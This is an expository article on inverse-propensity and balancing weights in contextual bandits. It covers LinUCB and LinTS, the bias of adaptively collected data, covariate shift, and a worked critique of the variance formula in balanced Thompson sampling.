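# Balancing weights in contextual bandits: correcting estimates for under-represented contexts

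## What is a contextual bandit, and what is an inverse-propensity weight?

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Each time, it receives recorded features of a case, picks one of a fixed set of actions, and observes only how well that action turned out. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, mention uses from news recommendation to mobile health. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payoffs wants to find the best one, but has to pay for each pull it takes to find out. "Contextual" means that the best machine can differ from one case to the next.

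The algorithm chooses its own data, so the data are uneven. It soon stops trying actions that look bad for a certain kind of person, and some kinds of people are rare to begin with. Its estimates for those people can then be wrong or imprecise, and later decisions depend on those estimates. Statisticians faced a similar problem much earlier, in surveys and in medical studies without randomisation. One of their remedies was to give more weight to observations that had little chance of entering the data. The simplest weight is one divided by that chance.

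### One round of the problem

*Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) suggests using a contextual bandit to choose a teaching method for each student in an online course. When a student arrives, the system reads the student's record, which might include earlier test scores and hours of study. This record is the *context*. The available methods are the *arms*, in this example video lessons and worked exercises. The system assigns one of them and later receives a test score between 0 and 1, the *reward*, before the next student arrives.

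The record of round $t$ contains the context $x_t$, the chosen arm $a_t$ and that arm's reward $r_t(a_t)$. The rewards of all other arms are never observed, so nobody finds out what the same student would have scored with the other method. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, the data include the correct answer even when the prediction is wrong, so the learner can correct itself.

A *policy* is the rule that gives each arm a probability of being chosen in each context. The usual measure of how well a learner does is its *regret*, the reward lost, summed over rounds, by not always choosing the best arm for the context:

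$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t)\big)\right],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the arm with the highest mean reward given $x_t$. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Half the students are well prepared and half are not, and the system currently follows the policy in the last column.

| Students | Mean score with videos | Mean score with exercises | Chance of getting videos |
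|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Less prepared | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Out of 1,000 students, about 50 well-prepared ones get exercises and lose 0.1 each, and about 50 less-prepared ones get videos and lose 0.3 each. The regret is 20, against a best possible total of 750. The learner does not have the two middle columns, so these 100 assignments are its only evidence of how the less favoured method works for each kind of student. Exploration and exploitation are in tension here because cutting these assignments would lower the regret now but leave any mistaken belief uncorrected.

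### How a linear bandit picks an arm

With two kinds of student, a table of averages would do. Real contexts hardly ever repeat, so the learner needs a model that carries what it found out from one student over to another. The standard choice is linear: the mean reward of arm $a$ in context $x$ is $x^\top\theta_a$, with an unknown vector of coefficients $\theta_a$ for each arm. The learner estimates $\theta_a$ from the rounds in which it chose arm $a$, and from no others, by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

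$$\hat\theta_a = B_a^{-1} X_a^\top r_a, \qquad B_a = X_a^\top X_a + \lambda I.$$

The matrix $X_a$ has one row for every student who got arm $a$, and $r_a$ lists their scores. The penalty $\lambda > 0$ pulls the coefficients towards zero and lets the learner invert $B_a$ even when an arm has fewer observations than there are features. $B_a$ also reflects how much evidence there is, since $x^\top B_a^{-1} x$ is large when few students resembling $x$ got arm $a$ and shrinks as more of them do.

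The two standard linear algorithms differ in how they use that quantity. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound), which computes for each arm

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top B_a^{-1}x}$$

and picks the arm with the highest total. The second term is an uncertainty bonus. An arm can win because it looks good, or because the learner has little evidence about it in this context. Under independence assumptions a value of $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$ makes the total an upper bound on the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$; for $\delta = 0.05$ that is about 2.4. Li and colleagues note that this may be larger than necessary and that tuning $\alpha$ can pay off. On a record of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, their method got 12.5% more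 clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

LinTS (linear Thompson sampling) replaces the bonus with a random draw. Thompson sampling, a heuristic from 1933, plays each arm with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. The linear version draws a coefficient vector $\tilde\theta_a$ for each arm from a Gaussian distribution centred on $\hat\theta_a$, with a spread proportional to $B_a^{-1}$, and picks the arm with the highest $x^\top\tilde\theta_a$. Arms with little evidence have widely scattered draws, so the algorithm sometimes picks them. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved that the regret of their version grows no faster than $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, provided that the true relation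 is linear. Their version uses one coefficient vector for all arms, whereas Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits*, start from the form with a separate regression for each arm.

A small calculation, separate from the table, shows the difference. Suppose all students are alike, so that the context is just the number 1, and $\lambda = \alpha = 1$. Then $B_a$ is one more than the number of times the learner has tried arm $a$. Suppose also that 99 students have had videos, with scores totaling 60, and 8 have had exercises, with scores totaling 4.5.

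- The estimates are 60/100 = 0.60 for videos and 4.5/9 = 0.50 for exercises.
- The bonuses are 1/√100 = 0.10 and 1/√9 ≈ 0.33, so LinUCB compares 0.70 with 0.83 and assigns exercises. It would do so every time it faced these data.
- LinTS draws from two Gaussians with these means and with standard deviations 0.10 and 0.33. The draw for exercises comes out higher about 39% of the time.

Both algorithms give the neglected arm another try, but LinTS, unlike LinUCB, gives every arm some chance of being chosen in this round, which matters for weighting.

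LinUCB and LinTS belong to what Foster and Rakhlin call the first generation of contextual bandits with provable guarantees. Newer methods, which combine an exploration rule with any regression model, are now standard in industry. The effect of weights is still easiest to see in LinUCB and LinTS, because every step has a formula.

### The propensity and its inverse

In the table's example, if every student got videos, the average outcome would be 0.6, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4. Among the 1,000 students, about 450 well-prepared and 50 less-prepared ones actually got videos, and their plain average is 0.76. This average is too high because the policy sent videos mostly to students who do well with them.

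The *propensity* $p_a(x)$ is the probability that the learner chooses arm $a$ in context $x$. In this example it is 0.9 or 0.1. The *inverse-propensity weight* of an observation is one divided by the propensity of the arm the learner chose. Among the students who got videos, each well-prepared student has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and each less-prepared student has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so the 450 well-prepared students count as 500 and the 50 less-prepared students also count as 500. Their weighted scores add up to 400 + 200 = 600, and dividing by 1,000 gives an average score of 0.6.

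The general argument takes one line. Let $Y(a)$ be the reward a case would yield under arm $a$, let $A$ be the chosen arm and $Y$ the observed reward, and let $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ equal 1 if the learner chose $a$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,Y}{p_a(X)}\,\Big|\,X=x\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,Y(a)\mid X=x]}{p_a(x)} = \frac{p_a(x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x]}{p_a(x)} = \mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x].$$

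The first equality holds because the observed reward is $Y(a)$ whenever the chosen arm is $a$. The second splits the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. The propensity cancels, and averaging over contexts gives $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]$, the mean reward of arm $a$ in the whole population. The estimate averages over all rounds, with a zero for each round in which the learner chose another arm.

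Inverse-propensity weighting is appealing mainly because it doesn't need any model of the rewards. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. The estimate from a single run can still be far off when some propensities are small and a few observations receive most of the weight.

The derivation requires two conditions. Splitting the product requires that, among cases with the same recorded context, the choice of arm is independent of the rewards the case would yield. This holds if the choice depends only on recorded information and perhaps a random draw. It fails if a tutor moves students to videos because they look discouraged and doesn't record that, and no weight computed from the record can correct the resulting error. The cancellation requires *overlap*, meaning that every arm has a positive probability in every context of interest. If less-prepared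 students never got videos, the weighted sum in the example would be 400 and the estimate 0.4. The estimate would leave out half the population, and nothing in the output would show it.

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, call treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" when both conditions hold. They also assume that one unit's response does not depend on the treatments other units receive. This assumption could fail in a course where students compete for the same tutor's time.

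Whether researchers can rely on these conditions depends on where the data came from. In an observational study of hospital records, for example, doctors chose the treatments and nobody recorded the probability of each choice. Researchers have to estimate the propensity by fitting a model of treatment on the recorded features, often a logistic regression, and they usually cannot be sure that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices. In a randomised trial, researchers set the treatment probabilities themselves, so they know the propensity and know that no unrecorded feature influenced who was assigned which treatment.

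A bandit that randomises is much like a trial whose assignment probabilities change from round to round. The program computes each action's probability from the recorded context and past data, so no hidden factor affects these probabilities, and it can store the chosen action's probability with the outcome. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) defines each record as the context, the action, the reward and the probability of that action. The probability depends on everything that happened earlier, but the derivation still holds for each round if we treat the past as fixed.

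LinTS has well-defined propensities, such as the 39% above, but with many arms there is no convenient formula for them, so one has to repeat the random draw many times and count how often each arm is chosen. LinUCB picks its arm deterministically, so given the past and the context its propensities are all 0 or 1 and overlap fails. Dimakopoulou and colleagues address this by treating the order in which contexts arrive as random and estimating propensities with a logistic regression. This makes LinUCB more like the observational case.

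### Where the weights came from

The idea comes from survey sampling. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) estimate a population total from a sample whose units had different chances of selection. They divide each sampled value by its unit's probability of inclusion and add up the results. If a business survey samples half of large firms and one in fifty small firms, each sampled large firm counts twice and each sampled small firm counts fifty times. Replacing "selected into the sample" with "assigned to arm $a$" gives the estimator derived above.

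Three decades later, Rosenbaum and Rubin named the propensity score and developed its theory for studies with two treatments. Their central result was that among units with the same propensity score, treated and untreated units have the same distribution of recorded features. Adjusting for this single number is therefore enough to remove the bias due to all those features. They applied the score to matching, grouping units into subclasses and regression adjustment. Weighting by the inverse of the score is another use.

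*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002, with an early version from 1995) uses the inverse-propensity weight inside a learning algorithm called Exp3. The paper studies bandits without contexts, where an adversary may set the rewards arbitrarily. Exp3 estimates the reward of the arm it played as the observed reward divided by the probability of playing that arm, and the reward of every other arm as zero. If an arm has reward $x$ and probability $p$, the expected estimate is $p\cdot(x/p) + (1-p)\cdot 0 = x$. This holds even if the rewards are not random, because the expectation is only over the algorithm's choice of arm. Exp3 also mixes a little uniform choice into its probabilities, so that each of the $K$ arms keeps a probability of at least $\gamma/K$ for a chosen constant $\gamma$. As a result, the algorithm keeps trying every arm, and no estimate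 can exceed $K/\gamma$.

With contexts, the same device can estimate the value of a whole policy. Given $t$ records, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the mean reward of a policy $\pi$ that picks one arm per context as

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s\,\mathbf{1}\{a_s=\pi(x_s)\}\,r_s(a_s),$$

where $w_s$ is one divided by the stored probability of the arm chosen in round $s$. Only the rounds in which $\pi$ agrees with the arm actually chosen contribute. In the course example, consider the rule that gives videos to well-prepared students and exercises to the rest. About 900 of the 1,000 students happened to get what this rule prescribes, and their weighted scores average out at 0.75, the rule's true value, even though the system never followed it. One record can score an enormous number of candidate policies in this way, and the algorithm searches among them for good ones while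 keeping every arm's probability above a floor. There is a catch in the searching. The estimate is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, but the policy with the highest estimate is partly the one with the luckiest errors, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that estimates of regret measured against it are generally biased.

In Exp3 and in policy search, the inverse-propensity weight multiplies a reward. It can also multiply each squared error in an arm's ridge regression. According to Dimakopoulou and colleagues, the 2014 policy-search paper was the first to mention such weighted regression for contextual bandits, but it did not include a systematic analysis. They added the weighting to LinTS and LinUCB and called the results balanced linear Thompson sampling (BLTS) and balanced linear UCB (BLUCB).

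## How does a learner's choice of actions distort its estimates, and what do weights restore?

A bandit's estimate for an arm can go wrong for three reasons. The reward model may be too simple, so that its fit depends on which contexts the policy happened to select. Early luck may determine how much data an arm gets, because a learner drops arms that start badly and may never collect the data that would correct an estimate that is too low. Or the first cases may all come from one kind of person, which leaves the learner with no data on anyone else. Inverse-propensity weights mainly correct for the overly simple model. They can also remove the effect of early luck, but doing so adds a lot of noise, and they do not improve estimates for kinds of people who have not arrived yet.

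These problems arise even though the program randomises. According to *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019), a contextual bandit assigns more people to an arm in regions of the context space where that arm did well before, which brings back the difficulties of observational studies. Choosing every arm with equal probability would avoid the imbalance, but, as Dimakopoulou and colleagues remark, that defeats the purpose of a bandit.

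### One number for two groups

Suppose 1,000 people arrive, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. One arm has an average reward of 0.7 for people in A and 0.3 for people in B. An earlier rule chooses this arm with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The learner then fits the simplest reward model, a single number per arm.

| | Group A | Group B | Estimated mean for the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
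| Arrivals | 800 | 200 | |
| Observations of the arm | 720 | 20 | 0.689 |
| Observations after weighting | 800 | 200 | 0.62 |

The plain mean is (720 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3)/740 ≈ 0.689. With weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, the 720 observations count as 800 and the 20 count as 200, so the weighted mean is 0.62, which is the average reward the arm would yield if everyone who arrived got it. This correction can change a decision. If another arm yields 0.65 for everyone, a learner that must choose one arm for all would wrongly reject it using the plain mean but choose it using the weighted mean.

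The weighted estimate of 0.62 is the best single number for the whole population, but it is still a bad prediction for group B, whose true value is 0.3, because one number cannot fit both groups. The weights reduce the error for group B only from 0.39 to 0.32, and they raise the error for group A from 0.01 to 0.08. If the other arm gave everyone a reward of 0.5, the learner would assign group B the wrong arm with or without the weights, and each person in B would lose 0.2 on average.

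Dimakopoulou and colleagues write that a learner with accurate propensities can get unbiased estimates of the reward for each range of contexts, even with a severely misspecified model. This is true of a weighted average computed within a range, such as the average of about 0.3 for the 20 observations from group B. But BLTS and BLUCB use predictions from one weighted regression fitted to all contexts, and the claim isn't true of those.

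### The policy inside the estimating equation

Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give the general version of this calculation. Their target for arm $a$ is the parameter $\theta_a^*$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X, Y(a);\theta_a^*)\big] = 0,$$

where the expectation runs over the whole population and $g$ is a known function. For least squares, $g(x,y;\theta) = x\,(y - x^\top\theta)$, and the solution is the best linear approximation to the arm's reward. With one number per arm, $x$ is always 1 and $g$ is just $y-\theta$.

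The learner cannot average $g$ over the population, because it sees $Y(a)$ only in the rounds in which it chose $a$. Ordinary regression, leaving aside the ridge penalty, sets the average over those rounds to zero:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}\;g(x_t,r_t;\theta) = 0.$$

Let $p_{a,t}(x)$ be the propensity in round $t$, with the extra subscript because the policy changes over time, and let $m_a(x;\theta)$ be the mean of $g$ among cases with context $x$. Given the past, the expected value of one term in the sum is

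$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\,p_{a,t}(X)\;m_a(X;\theta)\,\big].$$

This is an average over contexts in which the policy's own probabilities multiply each context's contribution. Dividing each term by the propensity cancels that factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[\frac{p_{a,t}(X)}{p_{a,t}(X)}\;m_a(X;\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[m_a(X;\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g(X,Y(a);\theta)\big].$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the policy. In the two-group example, the unweighted equation is 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.7 − θ) + 0.2 × 0.1 × (0.3 − θ) = 0, which gives θ ≈ 0.689. Weighting removes the factors 0.9 and 0.1, and the solution becomes θ = 0.62.

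The same formula shows why a correctly specified model does not need the weights. If the model can match the true mean reward in every context, then at the true parameter $m_a(x;\theta_a^*)$ is zero for each $x$ separately, whatever factor the policy multiplies it by. With separate numbers for A and B, the brackets become (0.7 − θ_A) and (0.3 − θ_B), and the factors 0.9 and 0.1 do not affect the solution. Guo and Xu stress that, under regularity conditions, the unweighted estimate is consistent for a correct model, meaning that it approaches the true value as data accumulate. Weighting is essential for consistency only when no correct model is available.

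In the example, adding one feature to the model helps group B more than any weight could, though the estimate of θ_B then rests on 20 observations. But Guo and Xu mention that the true reward process is rarely known, that relevant features may be missing or mismeasured, and that practitioners often choose a simple model to keep the estimates stable. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* warns that if the assignment rule uses a feature that also affects outcomes, later estimation has to control for that feature. A complicated early rule therefore makes later modelling harder.

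### When the slope depends on the policy

With a linear model, the distortion affects slopes as well as averages. Chen, Lu and Song (2020) explain in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making* that if the true relation is curved, its slope differs from one region of contexts to another, so data from a greedy policy and data from a random policy produce different fitted lines.

Students have taken 0, 1 or 2 earlier courses, in equal numbers. Worked exercises give these three groups mean scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which no straight line can match. The learner already has the correct mean scores for videos, which are 0, 0 and 0.5, so exercises are better on average for all three groups. It currently assigns exercises with the probabilities in the third column. The fitted lines are what the learner would get with unlimited data.

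| Earlier courses | True mean with exercises | Chance of exercises | Unweighted line | Weighted line | Mean with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The unweighted line predicts 0.41 for students with two earlier courses, less than the 0.5 they get from videos. The learner therefore keeps its current probabilities, collects more data of the same composition and fits the same line again, so more data will not correct the mistake. The weighted line predicts 0.70, and the learner switches to exercises. Unlike in the two-group example, the weights fix the decision for the students on whom the policy rarely tried exercises, because a line is flexible enough to fit them more closely. The prediction for students with one earlier course gets worse, rising from 0.29 to 0.40 against a true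 value of 0.2, but this does no harm here.

If the policy had started with a probability of 0.9 for all three kinds of student, the unweighted line would have been the same as the weighted one, and the learner would have stayed with exercises throughout. An unweighted learner can therefore end up in either state, depending on where it starts. Guo and Xu simulated this kind of feedback loop, and LinUCB settled near one of two estimates depending on chance early in the run.

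Chen and colleagues proved that both ordinary and inverse-propensity-weighted regression are consistent in a two-armed bandit, but under different conditions. In round $t$, their ε-greedy learner picks the arm that looks best with probability $1-\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise picks at random. If the linear model is correct, ordinary least squares is consistent provided that $t\varepsilon_t^2$ grows without limit, so the exploration rate may fall to zero as long as it falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the model is misspecified, the weighted regression recovers the "least false" parameter, which gives the best linear approximation over the whole population. This requires $\varepsilon_t$ to stay above a positive constant, because the weights could otherwise grow without bound. The learner therefore never stops making random choices, which keeps its average reward below that of the best linear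 rule.

Measurement error can also let the policy distort a regression, even when the reward is exactly linear in the true context. Suppose the context is a patient's mood and the learner sees only a short survey. If the variance of the survey's noise is known, the standard correction subtracts it from the spread of the recorded values. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (2023) explains why this fails in a bandit with several arms. The learner picks arms using the noisy readings, so if it gives an arm to people with high readings, it tends to select people whose noise is positive. Among them, the noise no longer has the properties the correction assumes, and the estimate is inconsistent unless the selection is corrected. Guo and Xu treat this as a case of their equation with a different $g$, and the same weights cancel the selection.

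### Unlucky arms stay underrated

The errors described so far disappear when the model is correct, but otherwise persist even with unlimited data. Adaptive sampling also causes an error that can occur even when the model is correct, though it usually fades as data accumulate.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) studied bandits without contexts, where the model is one mean per arm and cannot be misspecified. They proved that every arm's sample mean is, on average, at or below its true mean if the learner satisfies two conditions. "Exploit" means that if the learner would choose an arm at one sample mean, it would also choose that arm at a higher one, other things being equal. "Independence of irrelevant options" means that when the learner doesn't choose an arm, that arm's past results do not affect which other arm it picks. Greedy selection,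 ε-greedy selection and a common upper-confidence-bound method satisfy both conditions, and Nie and colleagues also extended the result to Thompson sampling.

A learner corrects its overestimates of an arm more than its underestimates. If the arm's first results are too good, the learner tries it again, and the new results pull its mean back down towards the truth. If the first results are too bad, the learner tries the arm less, so the low mean stays as it is.

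This distortion can be calculated exactly in their smallest example, which has two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The learner tries each arm once, then uses the third round on the arm with the higher result, or on arm 1 if they tie. If both arms give 1 with probability 0.5, the four possible pairs of first results are equally likely.

| First result of arm 1 | First result of arm 2 | Third round goes to | Expected final mean of arm 1 |
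|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | arm 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | arm 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | arm 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | arm 2 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.4375, but the true mean is 0.5. If the learner had tried arm 1 again in the last row too, the arm's expected mean there would have been 0.25 and there would have been no bias. For general success probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the bias of arm 1's estimated mean is $-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$.

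In simulations with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, Nie and colleagues found biases between −0.25 and −0.37 after 8 to 40 rounds. These biases were at least as large as the difference the learner had to detect between the two best arms, whose true means were 1.0 and 0.75. With ε-greedy selection, the bias was essentially gone after many rounds. With pure greedy selection, it was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds, because the learner never goes back to an arm it has abandoned.

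It would be wrong to conclude that bandit data always understate how good an arm is. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier paper misleading for practitioners, since its theorem covers only an arm and a stopping time that the analyst fixed in advance. They derive a formula for the bias of a fixed arm at any stopping time:

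$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of times the learner tried arm $k$ and $\hat\mu_k$ is its sample mean. If good results lead to more trials, the covariance is positive and the bias negative. If good results end the experiment early, the sign reverses. An analyst who keeps trying an arm with a true mean of 0.5 until its first success will on average report 0.69. Picking out the arm that looks best at the end also pushes the estimate upwards, and Shin and colleagues show that the net bias can then be positive. A company that deploys the winner of a bandit experiment may well get less than the record promised.

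These theorems concern bandits without contexts. Something similar plausibly happens in a regression, where a few bad early results for one kind of person can make the learner choose an arm less often for everyone similar. But Dimakopoulou and colleagues call estimation in contextual bandits "qualitatively different", and these proofs don't show whether the estimates there would be too high or too low.

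Weights can remove this bias too. In the inverse-propensity average over all rounds, each term has the right mean whatever happened in earlier rounds. A rare return to an unlucky arm gets a large weight, which offsets the many runs in which the learner never went back. But when Nie and colleagues tried this with ε-greedy data, the mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain sample mean. They also note that the method does not readily apply to greedy or upper-confidence-bound rules, which do not choose at random. The inverse-propensity average is exactly unbiased, but a weighted regression can still be biased in small samples because it divides by a random sum of weights.

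Nie and colleagues preferred two other remedies. The first draws two results each time, using one to decide what to try next and the other for estimation. This is unbiased but discards half the data, and the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than with the plain mean. The second maximises the likelihood of the data conditional on the learner's sequence of choices. In all the short experiments, it left at most 18% of the original bias and lowered the mean squared error. However, it requires knowing the selection rule and adding some randomness to the choices.

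### Rarely tried arms and rarely seen contexts

In the two-group example, group B contributed only 20 observations of the arm because just 200 of the 1,000 arrivals came from group B, and the learner chose the arm for them with a propensity of 0.1. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for the low propensity by counting each observation ten times, which raises group B's weighted count from 20 to 200. It does not correct for group B's smaller share of arrivals, which is correct if one in five future arrivals will also come from group B.

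Often the early arrivals do not resemble the later ones. Dimakopoulou and colleagues give the example of an online course whose early adopters differ from the students who join later. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, separate the two kinds of change formally. The old data follow a distribution of contexts $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ and a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)$, and the question concerns new ones. Assuming that the reward for a given context and arm stays the same, the full weight is

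$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}.$$

The mean reward of giving arm $a$ to everyone corresponds to $\pi_{\text{new}}=1$, which makes the second factor the inverse-propensity weight. The first factor equals 1 only if the population has not changed. If half of all later arrivals come from group B, the arm's mean reward across all later arrivals is 0.5, so the weighted estimate of 0.62 is too high. Multiplying the weights by 0.5/0.8 for group A and 0.5/0.2 for group B would correct the estimate, but each of the 20 people in group B would then have a weight of 25.

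A learner knows the second factor because it chose the arms itself. It does not choose who arrives, so it would have to estimate or guess the first factor. No weight helps if some kind of person is missing from the data. *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts* (2020) points out that contexts typical of the new population may never have appeared in the old one, and that the old population can bias a learner towards choices that are poor for the new one.

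Dimakopoulou and colleagues simulated this problem. Contexts have two features, each normally distributed around 0, but in an initial batch of 50 cases both features lie between −1.15 and −0.85. There, the three arms have mean rewards of about 0, 1 and 2, and any model fitted to the batch ranks them in this order everywhere. For a case with both features equal to 1, the true means are 4, 1 and −2, so the ranking is reversed. The learner assigned the initial batch to the three arms with equal probability, so every propensity is one third, every weight is 3, and weighting does not change the relative importance of the cases. The weights start to matter only when other kinds of cases arrive and the learner assigns one of them to the arm with the lowest estimated reward, either by chance or because its estimates are uncertain. Such a choice has a low propensity and so a large weight, which means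 a few of these observations can outweigh the early batch.

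## How do balanced Thompson sampling and balanced UCB work?

BLTS and BLUCB work like LinTS and LinUCB, except that they weight the observations in each arm's ridge regression. The published variance formula omits a division, and the propensities differ from the probabilities with which the learner chose arms.

### One round, step by step

The user of BLTS sets three numbers: the ridge penalty $\lambda$, a threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for the propensities, and a factor $\alpha$ (1 by default) that scales the random draws. Until every arm has an estimate, the learner picks uniformly among all arms, including those it has already tried. This phase lasts 5.5 rounds on average with three arms and about 29 with ten. After that, each round $t$ runs as follows.

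1. For every arm $a$, the learner draws coefficients $\tilde\theta_a$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat\theta_a$ and variance $\alpha^2 V_a$, where $V_a$ is the estimated variance of $\hat\theta_a$.
2. It chooses the arm with the highest $x_t^\top\tilde\theta_a$, observes the reward and adds the new observation to $X_a$ and $r_a$.
3. For each observation $s$ of that arm, old or new, it computes the propensity $p_a(x_s)$ and the weight $w_s = 1/\max(\gamma, p_a(x_s))$. The weights form the diagonal of a matrix $W_a$.
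4. It refits the arm's regression: $B_a = X_a^\top W_a X_a + \lambda I$ and $\hat\theta_a = B_a^{-1}X_a^\top W_a r_a$.
5. It recomputes $V_a$.

The other arms keep their old weights until the learner next chooses them. BLUCB replaces the first two steps with LinUCB's rule, which picks the arm with the highest $x_t^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top V_a x_t}$. BLUCB then reweights and refits in the same way.

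The estimate in step 4 minimises $\sum_s w_s(r_s - x_s^\top\theta)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so an observation with a weight of 10 has the same influence as ten identical observations with a weight of 1. The threshold caps this influence. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a propensity of 0.04 gives a weight of 10 instead of 25, which limits the noise but leaves some of the distortion. Dimakopoulou and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They also mention that other balancing weights, such as those from approximate residual balancing, could replace $w_s$.

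The weights also weaken the penalty. If each of the $K$ arms has propensity $1/K$, every weight is $K$, and the fit is the same as an unweighted one with a penalty of $\lambda/K$. This probably mattered little in the experiments, because $\lambda$ was chosen by cross-validation at every update.

Two misprints would make a literal implementation fail. The conference version computes a weight for every past round instead of only those in which the learner chose arm $a$, so $W_a$ and $X_a$ do not match in size. The extended version by Dimakopoulou and colleagues includes the missing check that arm $a$ was chosen. Both versions write $X_a^\top\hat\theta_a$ in the variance, but the dimensions require $X_a\hat\theta_a$.

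### The variance lacks a division

With that transpose corrected, the published variance is

$$V_a = B_a^{-1}\,\sum_s w_s\,(r_s - x_s^\top\hat\theta_a)^2 .$$

As printed, the algorithm uses the sum of squared residuals where one would expect an estimate of the noise variance, without dividing by the number of observations. The sum grows in proportion to the amount of data and $B_a^{-1}$ shrinks in inverse proportion, so their product approaches a constant and the algorithm's uncertainty does not shrink with more data.

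Suppose all cases are alike, all weights are 1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 observations of an arm, the residual sum is about 4 and $B_a$ is about 100, so the draws have a standard deviation of 0.2. It is still 0.2 after 10,000 observations. If two arms differ by 0.1 in mean reward, the worse one gets the higher draw about 36% of the time, however long the learner runs. Dividing the variance of the draws by the number of observations reduces their standard deviation to 0.02 after 100 observations and 0.002 after 10,000.

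The intended formula evidently divides by the count. The proof in the appendix to the extended version sets the residual term equal to the noise variance times the average weight, which is the result of that division. The paper's code may also have divided by the count.

A literal implementation has another problem when rewards are 0 or 1. If an arm's first reward is 0, its estimated coefficients and residual are 0, so $V_a$ is also 0. Every later draw for this arm is then exactly 0, and the learner won't choose it again while any other arm's draw predicts a positive reward, which can be a long time. Dividing by the count does not fix this. An implementation therefore needs a positive minimum for the noise estimate, or a fixed value for it until the arm has several times more observations than there are features.

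### Does balancing prolong exploration?

Dimakopoulou and colleagues write that balancing "will lead to lower estimated precision in the reward functions" and so keep the learner exploring for longer. Unequal weights usually do make an estimate noisier, but the learner explores according to the precision it estimates, which can rise even when the actual precision falls.

We can check this with the two-group example from the last section. The learner had 720 observations of an arm from group A, with propensity 0.9, and 20 from group B, with propensity 0.1. This time we assume the model is correct, with a separate mean for each group. For each variance formula, the table shows how many equally weighted observations would give the same variance, ignoring the small effect of $\lambda$.

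| Variance formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| LinTS, unweighted | 720 | 20 |
| BLTS as printed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| BLTS, residual sum divided by the count | 592 | 148 |
| BLTS, with squared weights (below) | 720 | 20 |

After the division, BLTS treats the 20 observations from group B as if they were 148. The matrix $B_a$ counts each of them ten times, but this repeated counting adds no information. For group A, the estimated precision falls a little, as the authors predicted. But in the contexts where the policy rarely tried the arm, where further exploration would be most useful, BLTS becomes overconfident and explores less than LinTS.

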